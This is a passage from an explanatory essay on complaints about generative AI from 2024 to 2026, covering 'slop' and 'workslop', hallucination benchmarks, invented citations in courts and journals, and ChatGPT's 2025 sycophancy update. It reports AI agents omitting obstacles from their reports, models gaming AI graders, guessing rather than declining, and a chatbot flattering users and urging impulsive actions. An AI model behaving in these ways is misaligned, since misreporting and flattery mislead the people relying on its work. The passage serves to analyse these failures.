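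Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines, made a similar point to Wired in 2025. He said that workers "know this has been a naked attempt to get rid of people", as quoted in Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?* Even if such an attempt fails, workers who believe they could be replaced may not ask for a raise. That would fit Slok's result, although whether it happened can't be determined from his data. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by the company Software Finder, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Lichtenberg reports that 45 per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason. The resisters earned about 20 per cent less than people who embraced the tools, but he cautions that managers and other well-paid people are more likely to adopt AI.

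Journalists have had to work with automation for longer than most workers. Before ChatGPT, news agencies were using templates to turn company results and sports scores into short articles. *Without journalists, there is no journalism* (Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 223 publications on automation in the media and found that journalists feared for their jobs and for their standing as the people who explain events to the public. Readers saw little difference in quality or credibility between automated and human articles, though they found the human ones easier to read. Most of that research predates ChatGPT, so it concerns much simpler systems.

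Automation could free reporters from routine work and give them time for investigations, as its supporters argue, but the employer decides whether to use the saved time for reporting or to employ fewer reporters. Even journalists whose jobs are safe stand to lose if a tool publishes mistakes under their newspaper's name. Newsroom unions therefore have two reasons to demand a say over AI, which Axios noted in 2023 was already a sticking point in their negotiations. Politico journalists won a contract requiring 60 days' notice before management introduced AI tools that would significantly affect their work. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement with two such tools, one that summarised live political events and another that wrote reports for subscribers.

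## 2024 to 2026: complaints about poor quality and sheer volume

The word "slop" caught on in 2024 as a name for careless, unwanted material that people make in bulk with AI. People object to slop because it wastes the time of everyone who has to read, check or remove it, even when it is accurate, legal and no threat to anyone's job.

### From pig feed to word of the year

In the 1700s "slop" meant soft mud. It later meant food waste, such as scraps for pigs, and then rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* dates references to AI slop back to at least 2022. In a 2024 post on X, a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" called slop "the term for unwanted AI generated content". Soon afterwards Simon Willison, the software developer who had warned critics in 2023 against calling AI useless, took up the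 word on his blog. He stressed that not all AI-generated material is slop, and reserved the word for material generated mindlessly and thrust on people who did not ask for it.

Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, made "slop" its word of the year in December 2025. The editors' examples included junk books, fake news that looks real and many talking cats. They thought the word was more mocking and less fearful than most talk about AI. In January 2026 the American Dialect Society, whose members study language, also chose "slop", which beat "rage-bait" by 161 votes to 111 in a run-off, according to Schneider (2026), in *American Dialect Society kürt „slop“ zum Wort des Jahres 2025*. The society had nominated "AI slop" a year earlier, but by 2025 people could often leave out "AI" and still be understood. The society also chose "that's AI", an expression of distrust, as the most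 useful phrase of the year.

These choices show that the word had become prominent, but not how many people shared the complaint. Merriam-Webster's editors said that people found slop annoying and also "ate it up".

### What counts as slop

The main definitions of slop use different criteria. In *40 posts tagged “slop”*, on his blog, Willison defines it as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality digital content produced "usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The American Dialect Society's definition is "low-quality, high-quantity content, most typically produced by generative AI", which allows for slop made without AI. Willison also quotes a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who defines slop as "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce", without mentioning AI or quality.

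| Definition | A good AI-made film that took a director months | Dull clips that someone films and posts in bulk | An accurate but padded chatbot memo that a manager asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | No | No, because nobody used AI | No, because the manager asked for it |
| Merriam-Webster | No | Probably not | Yes, if padding counts as low quality |
| American Dialect Society | No | Yes | Doubtful, since it is only one memo |
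| Neurotica | No | Depends on the clip | Yes |

All four definitions exclude the film, but Neurotica's does so only if it compares the maker's effort with that of a single reader or viewer, and leaves out effort that the reader finds worthwhile. If 100,000 people watch a 90-minute film, they spend 150,000 hours on it in total, which may well be more than the crew did. The same is true of any best-selling novel. Even with both conditions, the definition gives no clear answer about the clips, because an unedited ten-minute video takes ten minutes to film and ten minutes to watch.

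Willison has stretched his own definition of slop. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to test whether the comments could change people's minds. One was written in the voice of an invented man with a Hispanic wife. Willison called this "grade A slop", although he noted that the researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them. He was upset by the deception rather than by carelessness.

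*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), which tried to make "slop" measurable, found no clear existing definition. It also points out that readers can consider human writing slop, and that plenty of AI writing doesn't strike them that way. Neurotica's definition has faults, but it is the most useful for understanding the complaint because it explains why someone might object to a text with no errors.

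### Cheap to make, expensive to read

Suppose an employee has three points to make to twelve colleagues. She spends two minutes having a chatbot turn them into a memo, then sends it without reading it. The memo is accurate and 1,500 words long. At 250 words a minute, each colleague needs six minutes to read it, or 72 minutes in total. If she had typed the three points herself, she might have spent five minutes writing, and each colleague might have spent half a minute reading.

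With the chatbot: 2 + (12 × 6) = 74 minutes

Without it: 5 + (12 × 0.5) = 11 minutes

The sender saves three minutes, but her colleagues lose 66. If one figure in the memo looks doubtful and four of them spend ten minutes each checking it, they lose another 40. A more accurate model could save those 40 minutes but not the 66, which is the main difference between the complaint about falsehoods and the complaint about slop.

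If someone uses a chatbot to expand three points into a 1,500-word memo, her colleagues could have their own chatbots reduce it to three points again. That would save most of the reading time, but the long version would have served no purpose, and each conversion could lose or distort something. The sender is partly at fault, since she could have asked for a short memo. But before chatbots, writing 1,500 words took long enough to discourage people who had only three points to make. A long document was also some evidence that its author had thought about the subject, and readers can no longer rely on that.

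Stack Overflow's moderators had complained of much the same imbalance in December 2022, before the word caught on. Volunteers had to check convincing answers that took almost no effort to post.

### Workslop

In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced the term "workslop" in Harvard Business Review for AI-made office work that looks finished but leaves a colleague to do the thinking or the repairs. Willison quotes a science teacher who described a case from a staff meeting that summer. A colleague presented slides for the first lesson, and almost everyone agreed to use them after a quick look. The slides kept rephrasing the same few sentences and left out important exam material.

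The researchers surveyed 1,150 American desk workers and described workslop to them without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Forty per cent said they had received some in the past month, and they reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each instance. About half of those surveyed thought senders less creative, capable and reliable. Of those who used AI at work, 18 per cent admitted sending workslop themselves.

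BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Those figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40 per cent of employees who received workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 would give about $22 million a year.

Collins (2025) explains in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* that the survey can't show that AI made anyone less productive. It asked about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that seemed unhelpful, poor or lazy. To estimate AI's effect on productivity, the researchers would also have had to ask how much time people lose to bad human work and how much they gain from good AI work. Collins suspects that people who send AI slop would have sent slop anyway. He also notes that 10 per cent of respondents said workslop made colleagues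 seem more creative, capable and intelligent, which suggests that some answered carelessly.

Collins is right about the productivity claim, and the dollar figures deserve little weight. His suspicion about the senders is less convincing because he overlooks volume. Someone typing a thoughtless report would often have stopped after two pages, but a chatbot can produce twenty just as easily. The survey is still reasonable evidence that many office workers receive work that annoys them and blame AI for it, though some may have blamed AI for a colleague's own bad writing.

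By March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford had gone on to survey nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to BetterUp's *Workslop*, 44 per cent of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month, and 55 per cent admitted to sending it. However, 84 per cent of the leaders surveyed said that AI saved them time, on average 6.5 hours a week. Employees reported losing far less than that to each piece of workslop, about two hours, but they may not be the people whose time AI saves.

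BetterUp blames workslop on overwork, declining trust and blanket orders to use AI, which push employees to produce something with a chatbot to show they have complied. The explanation is plausible, but BetterUp sells the coaching it recommends as a remedy.

### Maintainers, moderators and librarians

The people who maintain open-source software can't safely skim a security report the way an office worker can skim a memo. The software is free for anyone to use and change, and maintainers encourage strangers to report its faults. A report may describe a real hole that criminals could exploit, so somebody has to investigate it.

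Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In May 2025 he announced that the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted a report it considered AI slop. He compared the reports to an attack that swamps a server with requests, and added, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time." By then the project had not seen one valid security report made with AI's help. That count reflects the models and users of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI can find now.

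A year later another open-source developer, Armin Ronacher, described a different problem. People who had noticed something wrong were asking a chatbot to write it up, and the resulting reports buried their observation under confident guesses about causes and fixes, most of them wrong. Ronacher wanted the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error instead. Unlike the worthless reports Stenberg complained about, these reports contained something useful, but Ronacher had to find it. Better guesses would help him, but he would still have to separate them from what the person had seen.

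Removing slop also takes work and can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In July 2025 Kyle Kingsbury, who was helping run a small online community, suspected that a marketing campaign was using a language model to write plausible applications for accounts. Moderators who accepted a fake applicant would get spam, but if they rejected a real person by mistake, that person would lose a link to the community. Kingsbury did not have the time or emotional energy to keep making these decisions.

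Some American libraries offer e-books through Hoopla and pay a fee each time a member borrows one. By early 2025 its catalogue was filling up with junk, such as a cookbook promising 2,000 days of recipes for people with fatty liver. Librarians were calling low-quality filler from suppliers "vendor slurry" before AI-written books existed. They were reluctant to remove the books because they oppose censorship, and a library official asked for labels instead.

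Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule in November 2025, a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Volunteer editors therefore don't have to argue about the merits of each generated article, but the rule also excludes articles that someone has carefully checked.

### Half the uploads, hardly any of the listening

The French music-streaming service Deezer has unusually good figures on volume because it has used software to detect AI-generated music since the start of 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026. These tracks made up more than half of all new music on peak days, but they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of those streams fraudulent in 2025.

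Streaming services divide royalties according to how often each track is played, so a fraudster can make money by uploading thousands of generated tracks and using software to play them. Fraud made up 8 per cent of streams across Deezer's whole catalogue in 2025, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If the 85 per cent figure still holds, plays of AI tracks by real people make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams.

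Deezer keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, and says this is why so few people hear them. The figures therefore can't show whether listeners have rejected AI music, or how popular the tracks would be if Deezer treated them like other music. They do show that a service can receive a great many AI uploads without its listeners hearing many of them, if it pays to limit their reach. In July 2026 Deezer said it would start deleting AI tracks that fraudsters used and those that nobody had played for six months. It also plans to let users hide all AI music from their searches by the end of the year.

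Deezer reports that its detector misses about two in every thousand AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in ten thousand human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it would miss about 180. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has an interest in making the volume of AI music seem large and the detector seem effective. The detector finds traces, usually inaudible, that AI models leave in the sound. It can identify a track's origin but not its quality, so Deezer excludes a careful musician's AI song from recommendations along with fraudsters' filler.

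### Whether people object to the work or its origin

Deezer had also commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries in November 2025. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97 per cent couldn't tell which were which. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, only 3 per cent passed, whereas about 12 per cent would have passed by guessing at random. Many participants must have mistaken something in the AI songs for a sign of a human musician. Even so, 80 per cent wanted labels on fully AI-generated music.

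The results of blind comparisons between human and AI writing depend on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to choose between human and AI excerpts. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing by roughly eight to one for quality and six to one for faithfulness to an author's style. The other readers had no clear preference on style and chose the AI text for quality in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

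The general readers hardly agreed with one another, though. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for quality, while the trained readers scored 0.41. The general readers preferred AI prose on average, but their individual tastes varied widely. The trained readers' verdict is still good evidence that some people object to the writing itself, because they disliked it without a label saying it was AI-generated.

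Other experiments keep the text the same and change only what people believe about its author. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 such experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Typically, participants read a short piece by ChatGPT and were told, at random, that either AI or a person had written it. On average, people rated the writing 6.2 per cent lower if they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried giving the AI a name and a picture, and describing it as a tool that people use, but nothing reliably reduced the effect.

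One possible objection is that ChatGPT's writing was poor and the label only prompted readers to notice. The researchers tested this in one of their last experiments, described in the paper's *Online Appendix*. They gave 1,572 people one of five short stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. Readers who thought AI had written the story rated its appeal about 0.39 points lower than those who thought a person had. A label crediting a person who had used AI lowered the rating just as much. Li, Liang and colleagues, in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, also found that disclosing AI help lowered ratings of essays and stories, especially if the AI had generated new content.

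Raj and colleagues think that people mark the work down because it seems inauthentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, the label made the writing seem less authentic, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the label no longer had a significant effect on ratings. In one experiment, adjusting for how much effort people thought the author had made turned the penalty into a small bonus. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not how authentic people found the writing. Someone who disliked a story for another reason may also have called it inauthentic.

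The experiments suggest that people object to both the work and its origin, and that the balance varies from reader to reader. A penalty of about 6 per cent is too small to explain the anger behind the word "slop". But none of the experiments tested slop. Participants were paid to read a short piece with some attention, whereas people usually complain of slop after seeing the same sort of thing many times. Colin Fraser, another writer whom Willison quotes, compares it to "ten million approximately identical cartoon selfies". A blind comparison of single excerpts can't detect that sameness. Thane Ruthenis, a blogger, at first enjoyed reading an AI research tool's summaries, but stopped enjoying them after coming to recognise them as slop.

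People can mind where something came from without being prejudiced. In November 2025 Felix Nolan complained on TikTok about a video game that repeats the same laboratory and factory on planet after planet. For Nolan, the point of exploring a big world is that everything in it "was made by someone for a reason". A better generator can't give that to a player who wants it. A widow might be disappointed for a similar reason if she learned that software had written a friend's condolence letter.

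People also have a practical reason to judge material by its origin. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* found that even capable language models fail to identify slop reliably, while Deezer can identify AI music almost without error. A person or company with too much to sort through may therefore exclude AI material because they can't easily filter out bad material. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it doesn't show that the excluded material is bad.

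### Whether every cheap medium produces rubbish

Scientific American describes slop as the latest in a long line of cheap, low-quality media. Ballads and small books that sold for pennies followed the invention of the printing press. In the early 1700s, poor writers around London's Grub Street produced pamphlets, satires and sensational stories so quickly that Samuel Johnson's dictionary later defined "grubstreet" as a term for inferior work. By 1908 the United States had about 8,000 nickelodeons, five-cent cinemas that showed films continuously. Much of this material was bad, but Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the Grub Street market, and Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese later learned their craft on low-budget films. On this view, people who dismiss all AI material will miss the few good works.

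The history is a good answer to the claim that AI can produce nothing of value, but a weaker answer to the complaint about volume. A Grub Street printer had to buy paper and pay a writer, so a pamphlet nobody wanted lost money. An AI track nobody plays costs its uploader almost nothing, and little stops them from making a thousand more. Scientific American concedes that the cost of making slop has fallen to near zero, while slop takes up other people's attention and creates doubt.

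The comparison also assumes that making rubbish teaches people to make something better. Scorsese learned by directing films, and hack writers at least had to do the writing themselves. Someone who spends months working with an image generator may learn a lot too, but a fraudster who uploads tracks in bulk for bots to play has no reason to improve them.

Customers chose to buy the pamphlets and cinema tickets. People who enjoy videos of talking cats also choose to watch them, and anyone who dislikes them can usually scroll past, so the historical reply works well for those videos. It doesn't work for the employee whose manager sends a twenty-page report, or for the library that pays for a junk cookbook.

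Soohoon Choi, whom Willison also quotes, expects competition to solve the problem in programming, because good code is cheaper to maintain and customers will prefer the AI models that write it. That may well be true when the customer has to maintain the code. But the people who sent AI-written reports to curl were not paying for Stenberg's time, so competition gave them no reason to stop.

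## 2024 to 2026: what became of the complaint about accuracy

Chatbots became much more accurate between 2024 and 2026, but people also used them more, and courts and journals kept finding invented sources. The number of court decisions about invented sources began to fall only in 2026. By then, some critics had shifted their attention to mistakes that are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

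### What the tests found

The complaint returned to the news in May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its US search results. One recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Unlike the invented Varghese case, these answers came from real pages. Letting chatbots look things up had been the most practical remedy in 2023, but chatbots that do so also have to distinguish jokes from serious advice. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and forum posts.

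A year later, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how well chatbots answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the project with the BBC. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and its journalists graded the answers. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 45 per cent of the 2,709 graded answers had at least one significant problem.

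Only 20 per cent of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, while 31 per cent had one with sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, so the 45 per cent were not all false. The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is therefore too strong, since an answer with no source can still be true. Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the other assistants. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it quoted a comedy programme as if it were news and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

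The BBC had published a similar test in February 2025. Between the two tests, the share of answers in which BBC journalists found a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, because chatbots compete with them for readers, but that would have applied equally to both tests. The accuracy of free chatbots in mid-2025 is also a poor guide to that of the best models of late 2026.

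By 2026, the best AI models did much better on hard factual questions than they had in late 2025. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The best models scored barely above zero. Artificial Analysis' results page from 2026 lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68 per cent, but scored 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gave slightly fewer right answers but was wrong on at most about 12 per cent, because it declined more often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second for right answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

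Developers' own figures also show progress, though they can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September. Early copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2 per cent for the new model and 12.2 per cent for its predecessor. A few hours later, the figures were 2 and 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available models perform. In both versions, the new model's rate was about a third of its predecessor's or less. But readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures if a change in measurement can halve a model's reported error rate within hours.

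The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started an independent test, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. However, chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules as current, or gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. These rules were not invented, but someone who relied on them could miss out on a benefit.

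### Why models still guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain the remaining hallucinations in two steps. They start with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose the judge then sees a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Leaving out some correction terms, the paper proves that:

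error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, the judge can do little better than guess, so it is wrong about half the time. A model that names a date anyway will then be wrong almost every time. The result also covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's R1 model, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model can fix that kind of mistake, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

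A model could answer "I don't know", though, and one that always did so would never hallucinate. The second step is that most tests create an incentive to guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. For example, a test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 3 for a wrong answer. A model that is 60 per cent confident can then expect:

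(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model that is less than 75 per cent confident does better by declining. At 80 per cent confidence, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. For any confidence threshold *t*, the right deduction is *t*/(1 − *t*). (The paper gives 2 points for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Artificial Analysis in effect deducts 1 point, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident.

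The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the tests. Chatbots refused to answer 3 per cent of questions in the BBC's first study and 17 of 3,113, or about 0.5 per cent, in the international study. Developers rewarding answers could explain the drop, but the companies may also have relaxed their rules about political topics. The explanation also does little to excuse developers, who choose which tests to tune their models for.

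Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing useful. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

### Fewer errors per answer, more answers

Harm can grow while error rates fall, because the total number of wrong answers rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If chatbots give 1 million answers and 10 per cent are wrong, people receive 100,000 wrong answers. If the error rate then falls to 1 per cent but the chatbots give 100 million answers, people receive 1 million wrong answers.

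News offers a rough example. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people surveyed worldwide by the Reuters Institute now use chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The error rate would have to fall by 30 per cent to cancel out that growth. The BBC's rate of significant problems fell by 27 per cent between its two tests, which would leave the total number of significant problems almost unchanged. However, the survey and the BBC's tests cover different periods, and the survey doesn't count how many questions each person asked.

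Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot needs to know its error rate, and in the example above that person is much better off than before. The total number of errors matters more to a judge or journal editor, who has to deal with every one that arrives. Errors can also hurt people who never used the chatbot. In BBC research cited in the EBU and BBC report, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

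### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law and AI in Paris, keeps the best running count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. He started the database in April 2025, two years after Mata v. Avianca, to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. Charlotin explains on its front page that it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out bare allegations and anything a court missed or ignored.

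The count rose quickly at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions by the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that about five cases were appearing a day, compared with two or three a month before Charlotin began counting. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, but *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the pace had slowed. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in just under eight weeks of the fourth.

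Charlotin gives most of the credit to better models. That is plausible, particularly since lawyers weren't using AI less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Models may have improved faster than use grew. But lawyers may also have learned to check AI's work. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a charity whose free software checks whether a cited case exists.

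Part of the fall may disappear as the count is updated. The 712 decisions from December and the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 2,102, about 230 short of the total. Charlotin must have added many older decisions late, so the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise too.

Lawyers may also be making mistakes that judges are less likely to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said the problem now often took the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. The cases in such a brief are all real, so the free checker would pass them. If errors like these replace invented cases, the database could shrink without any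 improvement for clients.

Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, Hicks notes, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer. Ignorance of the risk can't explain every case. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would stop citing invented cases and then did it again in the next sentence.

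Charlotin's experience also suggests that public attention didn't simply follow the number of errors. He told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months, and that demand has eased since. Those six months ended around October 2025, when the count was still rising towards its peak. One person's account is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that journalists lost some interest in the story before the problem began to shrink.

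### Invented references in research

Scientific papers have a worse record than courts. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

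Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, projecting the last months from the trend up to August. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that this was when AI tools began to search for literature and add citations by themselves.

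The steep rise in invented references is well established, but the total is uncertain, and the two audits' figures differ enormously. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, gained about 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone. Topaz's team found 4,046 in part of the same archive over more than three years, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Topaz's team counted only references that it could individually identify as probably fake, so it will have missed some. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole increase in unmatched references to AI, but some of it could be ordinary errors that became more common for other reasons.

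Zhao and colleagues found that the invented references were spread thinly, typically one or two among many real ones, so a few fraudulent papers can't account for them. The pattern suggests that authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking all of it. Peer review rarely helped. When the researchers compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions, 85 per cent of the unmatched references were still there. Different incentives may explain why the courts improved first. A lawyer has an opponent who gains by finding a fake case and a judge who can impose a fine, while a scientist's reviewers are usually unpaid and have little reason to look up every title.

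The check is easy to automate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of ten models and 69,557 citations, found that requiring three or more models to agree on a citation raised accuracy from 16.5 to 95.6 per cent. The models produced formal citations only when asked. Consultants, like scientists, have been caught using invented references, and in October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained some.

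### Mistakes that a citation check misses

As models improved, many people who had complained about accuracy changed their complaint rather than dropping it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) accepts that AI tools may be hallucinating less, but argues that the remaining errors are more plausible and that people who trust a tool stop checking it. One of its examples is software that drafts doctors' notes and often leaves out details such as how long a patient has had a symptom.

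Furze, who advises organisations on AI, argues in *Problem Patterns in AI* that critics have focused too much on hallucinations. A summary can overstate how certain a conclusion is, or treat a minor point as equal to the main one, without containing a false statement. When Furze asked people on LinkedIn what could damage a reputation, they rated hallucinations well below flawed judgement and obvious slop. Furze calls the poll "totally unscientific", and respondents probably think about AI more than most people do.

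Omissions matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps and then reporting back. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the annual total. Its addition is correct and it has invented no source, but the manager has a wrong number and no reason to doubt it.

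OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models can report obstacles when told to. The incentive to omit them may resemble the one Kalai and colleagues describe. Training will favour work that looks finished over an honest report of what went wrong if the grader gives it more credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, regards Astra as highly intelligent but very unwise. He complains that it is very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted.

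The research group Epoch AI tested judgement more directly by giving six models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings.

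Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard, so the results may not apply to other employers. The standard is far higher than the one Stack Overflow's moderators applied in 2022, when they only asked whether an answer was correct. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer who uses a model to check work may not find out that a person did it better.

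## 2025 and 2026: complaints about dependence, schooling and data centres

In 2025 and 2026, many people objected to generative AI for reasons that did not depend on having used it, such as a child confiding in ChatGPT or a data centre planned next to their farm. Parents sued OpenAI over their children's deaths and campaigned to get chatbots out of classrooms, while residents fought data centres that they feared would raise their bills and use up their water.

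### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The chatbot began to praise people and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to win approval instead of improving them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

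The fault came from how OpenAI trains a model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

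Suppose someone announces that he is leaving a secure job to sell scented candles. An encouraging answer scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.4 on the main signal, while a frank one scores 0.5 and 0.8. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.) If approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins:

encouraging: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.50

frank: (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.74

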